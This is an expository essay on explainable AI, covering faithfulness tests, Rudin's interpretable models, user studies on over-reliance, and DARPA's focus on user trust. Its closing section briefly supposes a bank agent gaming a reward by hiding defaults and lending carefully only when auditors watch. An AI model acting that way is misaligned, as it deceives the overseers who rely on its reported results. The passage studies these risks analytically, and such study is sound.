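Other researchers have tried to train models to explain themselves faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples from the words that a feature attribution method rates as most influential. The paper sensibly calls these examples "pseudo-faithful", since they can be no more accurate than the attribution method that produced them.

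*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to define faithfulness more precisely. It calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes the input, and if the changes are of a kind the model was trained on. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about attributions that fail the first condition, and the trick on LIME and SHAP violates the second by relying on inputs that the model would never receive in normal use. The paper traces every failure of post-hoc methods that it discusses to violations of one or both conditions, and uses the conditions to design language models that are interpretable from the start.

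Researchers have not settled on one standard for faithfulness, however. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". The available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so the same type of explanation can look faithful for one task or model and unfaithful for another. A bank can answer a specific question about a small credit model by changing the applicant's file and rerunning the model. When a language model writes a page of reasons, it is often unclear which change to the input would test them.

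## Should important decisions be made by interpretable models instead?

A bank that uses a short scorecard doesn't need LIME or SHAP, because a refused applicant can add up her own points. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks banks, courts and hospitals should nearly always use models this easy to follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining black boxes perpetuates a bad practice, since people could usually build a model that doesn't need a separate explanation.

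### The argument

Rudin starts by arguing that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box completely, it would be a readable version of the model, and the bank could use it instead. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants, the woman who gets the bank's letter can't tell whether she is one of the other 10 percent.

An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal record, which correlate with race in the data. Someone could imitate such a model with a formula that includes race and conclude that a defendant got a high score because he is black, although the original model never used race. Rudin thought ProPublica had made this mistake when it fitted its own formula to the COMPAS scores. Her criticism doesn't affect the racial gap in error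 rates, which the journalists measured directly.

This reasoning is sound for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but weaker for one that answers a narrower question. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" can be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin objected that several different changes would usually have been enough, and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. That makes the explanation less useful but not false.

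Complicated models also make human error more likely. The COMPAS score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspected that many don't know this. If staff mistype 1 percent of answers, about three quarters of questionnaires with 137 questions will contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent of those with three questions, though a single mistake probably matters less in the longer questionnaire.

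Much higher accuracy might justify these drawbacks, but Rudin argued that black boxes often don't offer it when the data is a table whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of past arrests. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading the results, correcting the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

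She also gave a theoretical reason. A limited amount of data usually can't identify one best model, so many different models do almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This argument is only about what is likely, and it offers little help where one type of model clearly performs best.

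Rudin concluded that anyone who wants to use a black box for an important decision should have to justify it. Yet according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning don't even try to build an interpretable model. Rudin said she had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but this claim is hard to test because her definition of "interpretable" varies by subject.

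### Three rules and 137 questions

The best-known evidence for her view is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
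4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues derived a rule list from the Florida data that ProPublica had published. On cases not used for training, their method was right 66.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS.

Their program, CORELS, looks for the list $f$ that minimizes

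$$\frac{\text{number of misclassified cases}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in }f$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program looks at how a list begins. If the first rule already misclassifies many people, later rules can't undo those errors. When these errors and the price of the rules so far already exceed the total for the best complete list, the program discards every list that begins that way.

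When the search ends, the program has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data. Older methods add one rule at a time and can miss the best combination, so a good short list may exist even when their result is bad.

Matching the accuracy of COMPAS doesn't show that a simple model can keep up with a complex one, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believed it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Random forests are a better comparison, and Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists were just as accurate. But both were right about two thirds of the time, which is a low standard for a decision about someone's freedom.

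The list also has racial gaps in its error rates similar to those of COMPAS, so making a model readable does not make it fair. But a court can see that the first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no criminal record, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

### A lending contest

In 2018 FICO, the company behind a widely used US credit score, invited researchers to build explainable models of credit risk. It supplied about 10,000 real applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 facts about each applicant. The models had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

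Accounts of the instructions differ. Rudin wrote that entrants had to create a black box and then explain it, while FICO described the goal as both high accuracy and explainability. Rudin and five colleagues decided not to build a black box. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), they described a model that sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own small scorecard, which gives a probability of default. The model then combines the ten probabilities:

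$$r_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{p\in P_k}f_p(x_p)\Bigr),\qquad r=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Bigr)$$

Here $f_p(x_p)$ is the number of points for fact $p$ in group $P_k$, and $r_k$ is the group's probability. The weight $\alpha_k$ sets how much the group counts toward the final probability $r$, $b_k$ and $b$ are constants, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For example, an applicant gets 1.799 points if an outside estimate of her credit standing is below 64, and 1.017 if it is between 64 and 70. The team constrained the points so that a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

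A later version, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), compares the team's model with others. The team tested the others on both the original numbers and yes-or-no versions of them, such as "is the estimate below 64?" The table gives the share of correct predictions on held-out cases.

| Model | Yes-or-no features | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
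| Duke's two-layer model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Best of six neural networks | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The top four models are too close to rank on the yes-or-no features. Preparing the data made more difference than choosing among them, which supports Rudin's account of how accuracy improves. But accuracy varied by about 2 points from one test split to another, so a real difference of half a point, or 50 decisions in every 10,000, could easily go undetected. The Duke team also set up the rival models itself, and Rudin's warning that researchers tend to put less effort into tuning the methods they want to beat applies to advocates of simple models too.

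The model isn't completely transparent either. The outside estimate combines several risk markers, so an applicant could follow every step of the calculation without knowing where the estimate came from. Ten scorecards are also a lot to read, and the team added shorter summaries. According to one, the model predicted high risk for all 700 past applicants who had an estimate below 63 and were using more than 73 percent of their available credit. Chen and colleagues pointed out that such a summary describes a pattern in the predictions but doesn't reproduce the calculation.

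FICO gave the Duke team a Recognition Award and gave the top score to the team whose explanations were most useful and quickest to read for a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction. FICO took the contest as proof that complex algorithms can be explainable, and Rudin as proof that the complexity was unnecessary. The results in the table support Rudin's view for this dataset.

### The accuracy gap on other tables of data

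Rudin, who had some DARPA funding, objected that DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability could amount to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. The chart ranked deep learning as the most accurate, which is wrong for tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees, such as XGBoost, generally beat deep networks on such data, and that additive models, which give each feature its own curve, remain competitive with neural networks, especially on small datasets.

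Boosted trees aren't readable in Rudin's sense, however, because nobody can follow the sum of hundreds of trees, so a fair test of her claim has to include them. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network whose features are meant to be interpretable. The network beat other interpretable models on nearly all the test datasets, matched XGBoost on two, and was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on three. The older interpretable models therefore mostly trailed XGBoost, which counts against the claim that there is usually no significant difference. But the researchers were presenting a new method and had a reason to want the older ones to look weak.

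*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. Methods that aim for very short models took significantly longer to train, but this probably matters little to a bank, which doesn't retrain a credit model every hour. The study compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it helps a bank choose one but doesn't show how much accuracy the bank loses by using an interpretable model.

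The accuracy gap could widen again. According to *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), the most accurate models for tabular data are now pretrained transformers, though these work only on smaller datasets and don't adapt well to interpretable modeling. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions one attempt to combine pretraining with interpretability, a network called GAMformer that produces all the curves of an additive model in a single pass. On present evidence, a bank that insists on an interpretable model usually loses little or no accuracy.

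### Can explanations make a model more accurate?

By 2021 DARPA's program managers had moved away from the chart too, and reported that explainability can improve performance. One of their examples was guided zoom, a technique for photos of things that look very similar. Turek gave these results:

| Photos | Network alone | With guided zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.9% | 88.3% |
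| Aircraft (100 variants) | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The technique relies on the fact that a network's first guess is often wrong when the right answer is among its next few. For dogs, the right breed was among the top five guesses 98.9 percent of the time. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Zoom*, used a saliency method to find the patch of the photo that best supports each leading guess. They then blacked out that patch, found the next best one, and repeated this once more. A second network, which had learned from such patches in correctly classified photos, rated how well each patch fits the guess. The final score for a guess $t$ is

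$$0.4\,v(t)+0.3\,e_0(t)+0.2\,e_1(t)+0.1\,e_2(t)$$

where $v$ is the first network's probability and $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the second network's ratings of the three patches. Suppose the first network gives 0.5 to one yellow bird, the vireo, and 0.4 to another, the chat. If the vireo's patches rate 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, its score is 0.37. If the chat's rate 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its score is 0.60, and the program changes its answer to the chat.

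The program got roughly 160 more bird photos, 120 more dog photos and 40 more aircraft photos right. The paper's figures differ from Turek's by 0.1 or 0.2 points for dogs and aircraft. When the researchers started from a stronger network, the gains shrank to 1.2 points for birds and 0.8 for aircraft.

Results on three sets of similar-looking objects can't show that explanations improve accuracy in general. They also don't show that the saliency method caused the gain, because the system also got a second network and a closer view of the photo, and Bargal and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that picked its patches some other way. More importantly, no person reads an explanation at any point. The finished system is more accurate, but its two deep networks are harder to follow than one. The result is evidence that a tool from explanation research can be a useful component, but it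 is weak evidence on whether a model that people can understand has to be less accurate.

### Photos and text

Pixels don't have meanings in the way that income and debt do, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepted this and agreed that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but she didn't think saliency maps solved the problem. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same on a photo of a dog, so a user learns which part of the photo the network relied on but not how it used that part.

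Rudin's alternative was a network that compares parts of a new photo with parts of training photos. To identify a sparrow, it might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to examples it has stored for each species. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. Because the network uses these comparisons to make its choice, they are a faithful explanation of that choice, which a saliency map may not be. She reported that such networks had so far been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

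This is an improvement, but it leaves a gap much like the one she found in saliency maps. The network learns what counts as similar, so a user who sees two matching throats can't tell whether the network matched them by color, texture or lighting. The method is also meant for photos, and a bank that wants a model to read an applicant's letters and business plan has no equally simple way to make each step visible.

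Rudin also conceded that post-hoc explanations have some use for images. One network that read chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. She wrote that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have exposed this.

### Readable models that people misread

Even with tabular data, a person can follow a model's calculation and draw the wrong conclusion. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists understood interpretable models better than SHAP charts but still missed most of the planted problems.

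Models classed as interpretable can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contour plots in popular additive models are often too irregular for anyone to compare with what experts know. He limited the effect of each pair of features to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as an additive model without pair effects and came close to models with unrestricted ones. Making an interpretable model readable can therefore mean giving up a little accuracy.

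Another risk of plain rules is that readers can mistake them for facts about the world. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement and that users shouldn't treat them as causal thresholds. A lender that reads "risk falls at an estimate of 64" could assume that something changes at 64, when 64 is only a convenient place to divide the data. Angelino and colleagues likewise wrote that their models only predict and can't be used to make policy.

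### Secret scorecards and Rudin's two proposals

An interpretable model doesn't help a defendant who isn't allowed to see it. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from its outputs. The score doesn't seem to depend linearly on age, although its creator had stated that it does. ProPublica had also assumed a linear relationship, and without that assumption the data no longer showed that COMPAS necessarily depends on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Nobody outside the company could settle how COMPAS used age or whether it depended on race, because the formula was secret.

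Secrecy and complexity therefore need different remedies, but companies have a reason to combine them. Rudin pointed out that rivals could easily copy a short secret model, which encourages companies to make secret models complicated. Her team doubted that FICO wanted a transparent model, and Chen and colleagues admitted that they may have served FICO's customers better than FICO itself.

Rudin suggested two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers could be paid a lump sum for an interpretable model instead of charging for each use. The weaker one would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

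The weaker law seems the better place to start, because it would produce the evidence the stricter one needs. It would also allow black boxes for problems where they really are more accurate. Its main flaw is that the seller would run the comparison and has an incentive to build a poor interpretable model. A program like CORELS would limit this, since it can prove that no better rule list of its kind exists for the training data. Regulators could also let outsiders build competing models, but outsiders would need access to the data. Researchers could test simple models against COMPAS and on FICO's lending problem only because ProPublica and FICO had released the records.

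## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on AI?

Even with a readable credit model, a loan officer has to decide when to overrule it. She can over-rely on the model by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its output when it is right. An explanation that builds appropriate trust should reduce both mistakes.

DARPA's teams rarely had the comparison groups needed to test whether explanations help people decide when to rely on AI. Researchers outside the program ran better-controlled experiments, mostly with ordinary people recruited online.

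### Readable models and overpriced apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighborhood had sold for, with help from a model that added up points for each apartment's features. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

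In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment before they saw its prediction. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed best, but they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate, because it was better than they were at pricing ordinary apartments.

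The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, far too much. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's errors. In the fourth, participants again saw the model's prediction first, and the disadvantage returned, except among people who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers thought the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

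These results complicate Rudin's case for readable models. The formula helped the researchers find the flaw in advance and design apartments that the model would misprice, but it did not help people who were working through one apartment after another. A bank that gives its officers a scorecard might therefore also want to flag unusual applicants. The participants were lay people, though, and a trained loan officer might notice more.

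### Advice that people accept too readily

Many earlier studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) listed eight in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In all eight, the AI did better still by itself. In one study, people recognized fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with help, while the AI alone scored 87 percent. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it looks like an improvement, even if they become no better at noticing its errors.

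Bansal's team therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening, about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions.

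Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the law questions, a researcher wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and the AI scored 84 percent. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89 percent, and when they also saw LIME's highlights, they scored 88 percent. On all three tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence. Highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand were no better than LIME's.

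On the beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an explanation leads a participant to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one, her score stays the same, and she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suspected that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

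The team also tried a design that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in doubtful cases, but their accuracy did not rise, since they still had to find the right answer themselves. On the law questions, 63 percent of the people who used this design found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have chosen a design that did not improve accuracy.

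Letting people ask questions about the AI's advice may not solve the problem. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a conversational assistant and found that people's better understanding and greater trust partly explained why they over-relied on the AI more. People who found the explanations useful rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and the two effects canceled out. Participants who did well on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions, so real understanding may help even if a feeling of understanding doesn't.

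### Law students and a biased bail model

The explanations in the experiments described so far were meant to be honest. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) designed misleading explanations and tested them on law students who had some knowledge of bail decisions.

The researchers first asked 47 students which facts a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to exclude race and gender and to include past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender but neither past jail terms nor missed court dates. They also wrote three simpler rule lists that imitated the model's outputs. They showed each of 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

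| What the students saw | Match with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An imitation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| An imitation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| An imitation with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

As Rudin had warned, an explanation that imitates a model can match it closely for the wrong reasons. If one district in the data contained all the defendants of one race and no one else, a rule based on district would give exactly the same results as a rule based on race. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a perfect match can mislead in this way. They had also warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but this evidently made little difference.

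Each percentage comes from only about ten students, but the gap between 9 and 88 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is good evidence for readable models, since nearly everyone who saw the real rules rejected them. It doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, because deciding whether to deploy a model is a different task from catching its mistake on one case. A rule that mentions race is easy to notice when someone is reading the rules to judge them.

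Six other students could query the model with a tool that showed, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This suggests that people are harder to mislead if they can choose their own questions, but the group was tiny.

### Fraud analysts and a stand-in for peer review

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two projects in which their group at Carnegie Mellon University tried to get closer to real work. In the first, the group worked with Feedzai, a financial start-up, to test explanations on professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. None of the three explanation methods tested, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, led to better decisions than the model's score alone.

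The second project concerned academic conferences, where organizers choose reviewers for each paper from a list that software generates. The researchers and an expert on peer review designed a substitute task in which other people matched a short summary to one of several articles. Some participants saw highlights from standard methods such as SHAP. Most of them thought the highlights helped, and they were more confident, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. The highlights had missed key passages, including one that distinguished the right article from the others.

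A method made for this task did better than both the score alone and the standard explanations. It highlighted sentences in the article that resembled the summary. The highlights showed people where to look, though they didn't explain the model.

The researchers also checked whether the explanations contained useful information. They trained a program on what an analyst would see, including the explanation, and tested how well it identified fraud. Chen and Talwalkar reported that the results agreed with the negative findings from the analysts, so the analysts' inattention is probably not the only reason the explanations failed. A SHAP chart is calculated from the model and the purchase, so it can't tell an analyst anything new about the purchase itself.

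### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people avoid the effort of studying each explanation and instead follow the AI or not based on a general impression of how good it is. The researchers tested three ways of making people think harder, which they called cognitive forcing functions. In the first, participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for its advice, and in the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

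The 199 participants looked at photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavor but fewer carbohydrates. The researchers simulated the AI, programming it to identify the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized and gave the carbohydrate savings and flavor match of each suggested replacement.

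| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without any AI. Total accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people with the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, which roughly canceled out the gain when it was wrong. For the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, the drop in over-reliance from 30 to 26 percent could easily be due to chance.

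People also preferred the designs that made them over-rely on the AI the most. On the whole task, when the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly helped only participants who said they enjoy mental effort.

The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because every group that got AI advice also got explanations. When the AI was wrong, it had always failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so that ingredient would have been missing from its list. Anyone who compared the list with the photo could have noticed, but most people who were shown the advice right away followed it anyway.

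### What the pooled experiments show

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together.

People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a medium to large effect. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores. People with AI did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better. In these studies, an organization that cared only about performance would usually have done better to use one or the other instead of combining them.

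Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI together performed, compared with people alone or with the better of the two alone. Which of the two was better at the task did matter. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The researchers thought that people who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust advice about it. They suggested that future work might pay less attention to explanations and more to what people and AI are each good at.

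This is the strongest evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. Explanations may still help in some cases, because the experiments varied widely and an average near zero can include both gains and losses. The survey by Rong and colleagues found similarly uneven results. Explanations made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on tests of understanding and on trust.

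The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint from October 2026. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the studies had tested the AI alone.

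This time explanations did seem to matter, as people gained more over working alone when the AI gave one (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues reported no such result when they compared the person and AI together with whichever did better alone. They called these comparisons exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The AI agents may also have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The gain over working alone also fits what Bansal's team saw. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will usually bring her accuracy closer to 90 percent, whether or not she can tell good advice from bad.

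### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. They described over-reliance as partly a strategic choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of doing so.

A simplified version of the argument gives a user three options: accept the advice, check the explanation, or do the task herself. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong and $b$ the value to her of avoiding a mistake. Checking takes effort $c_e$ and doing the task takes effort $c_t$. If both would catch every mistake, checking is her best option when

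$$c_e<c_t\quad\text{and}\quad c_e<p\,b$$

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and avoiding a mistake is worth 50 cents to her, so $p\,b$ is 10 cents. If checking feels like 4 cents of effort and doing the task herself feels like 15, she should check. If the explanation is so dense that checking feels like 12 cents, she will accept the advice without reading the explanation. If doing the task feels like only 3 cents, she will do it herself and ignore the explanation.

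In experiments by Vasconcelos et al., when the task was harder, people who saw explanations used them and over-relied on the AI less than people who saw only its predictions. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for good work. People also gave up some of their pay to get help from an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

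The argument may also explain some of the negative results. In the meal experiment, only the top performer in each batch of participants earned a $3 bonus, so most people had little reason to check the list of ingredients. But Bansal's team paid participants for accuracy, and explanations still led them to accept more wrong answers on two of the three tasks. The law questions were also fairly hard, taking about a minute each.

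A more likely problem in those experiments is that checking the explanation did not catch the mistake. A few highlighted words of praise don't show that a beer review is positive overall, so the reader still has to read the rest. For the law questions, the researchers wrote arguments for wrong options as well as right ones, and judging such an argument takes much the same reasoning as answering the question. In the apartment experiments, the mistake was in the formula itself, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it.

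The defense therefore holds when a task is laborious, a mistake matters to the user, and the explanation points to something she can quickly verify. The highlighted sentences in the matching task nearly meet these conditions, since a person can compare them with the summary. A list of SHAP values for a loan applicant mostly doesn't. The loan officer can see that high debt lowered the score, but not whether the applicant would repay, which she may not learn for years. But if the list includes a missed payment in March, she can check the payment record and may find that the bank confused two customers.

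## Why did the movement aim at user trust rather than AI safety?

A loan officer who looks up a missed payment is guarding against a model's mistakes. People who work on AI safety share that concern, but many also worry that a capable system may pursue aims its makers did not intend.

Both problems can arise at the same bank. Ordinary safety is about systems that fail in use. For example, a credit model that learned from good years may misjudge applicants in a recession. The other problem could arise if the bank rewarded a software agent for keeping the reported default rate low. The agent could learn to lend struggling borrowers the money for their next installment, which would keep the reported rate low while the bank's eventual losses grew. This would not be a malfunction, because the agent would be doing exactly what the bank rewarded. A more capable agent might also learn to lend carefully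 whenever auditors were watching.

XAI researchers worked a good deal on ordinary failures and very little on AI systems pursuing unintended aims. Four things could explain this: the military customer that paid for DARPA's program, accountability laws, companies with nervous buyers, and the technology of the time. The military customer and the technology best explain DARPA's choices, while the laws and the companies mostly shaped the field later.

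### The analyst who had to sign her name

Early in the program, Gunning met intelligence analysts who used machine learning. One told him that the algorithms recommended items for her to investigate, but she had to put her name on any recommendation that went forward, and she, not the algorithm, would get the blame if it was a mistake. He recalled this in a January 2019 TechTalks interview, *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*.

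Gunning gave a similar reason to the magazine of AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. He said that an answer alone may be fine for many commercial uses, but some government, military and medical users need to know exactly how the AI approached a decision.

DARPA likewise opened its 2016 call by warning that the effectiveness of AI systems "will be limited by the machine's inability to explain its decisions" to users. This warning presents opacity more as an obstacle to using AI than as a danger.

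The type of funding also favored work on user trust. DARPA classed XAI as applied research, which its briefing slides define as finding the means to meet "a recognized and specific need". An analyst who hesitates to sign has such a need. Research on systems with hidden aims, which nobody had yet built, would have been much harder to justify under that heading. DARPA also told bidders that it was already talking informally with defense agencies that might adopt the results.

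Documents support this explanation well, but it covers only DARPA. Ribeiro and colleagues had put the word "trust" in the title of the LIME paper six months before the call came out.

### Laws and buyers

European law, which makes companies accountable to the people their decisions affect, clearly influenced counterfactual explanations. But it can't explain DARPA's choice, because the agency spent 2015 planning its program, before the European Parliament approved the law. By 2021 Turek's list of the users of explanations included policymakers and regulators, who needed to see that a system's decisions were defensible and met legal requirements.

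A right to explanation would also do little to reveal an unintended aim. In the bank example, the struggling borrower gets the extra loan, so she has no refusal to contest. The harm shows up only in the bank's accounts, across thousands of loans.

Companies did more to spread the aim of user trust than to set it. They had a commercial reason to talk about trust, since nervous customers were abandoning AI projects, but the first of the big companies' toolkits came out in September 2018, two years after DARPA's call. The engineers who became the main users of explanations were mostly looking for faults in their own models, which is closer to ordinary safety work than to reassuring a buyer.

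### Classifiers and game players

When a classifier labels a video clip "two trucks loading", an analyst decides what to do about it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) said that systems which only make recommendations typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". This research agenda was published in June 2016, two months before DARPA's call.

Autonomous systems are riskier, but in 2019 Gunning told TechTalks that those trained through deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet". DARPA was preparing for a time when such systems would control aircraft, underwater vehicles and cars.

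The technology therefore explains why hidden aims seemed remote, but it does not fully explain why XAI researchers paid so little attention to unintended ones, because six of DARPA's 11 developer teams worked on autonomy, often with agents that learned from rewards. Such an agent can learn something other than what its designers intended, as Charles River's Amidar player did. The researchers had found a gap between what the agent seemed to be doing and what it had learned. Such gaps are a basic concern of safety research, but the researchers treated this one mainly as an obstacle to explaining the agent.

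### From "apocalypse" to "distant curiosity"

Some of the demand for XAI came from the fears that also drive AI safety. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues recalled that the popular press of 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a coming "AI Apocalypse". They wrote that everyone wanted to know how to understand, trust and manage these seemingly inscrutable systems.

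Six years later, they wrote that the AI apocalypse "has faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". They attributed this to a more accurate understanding of what deep learning could and could not do.

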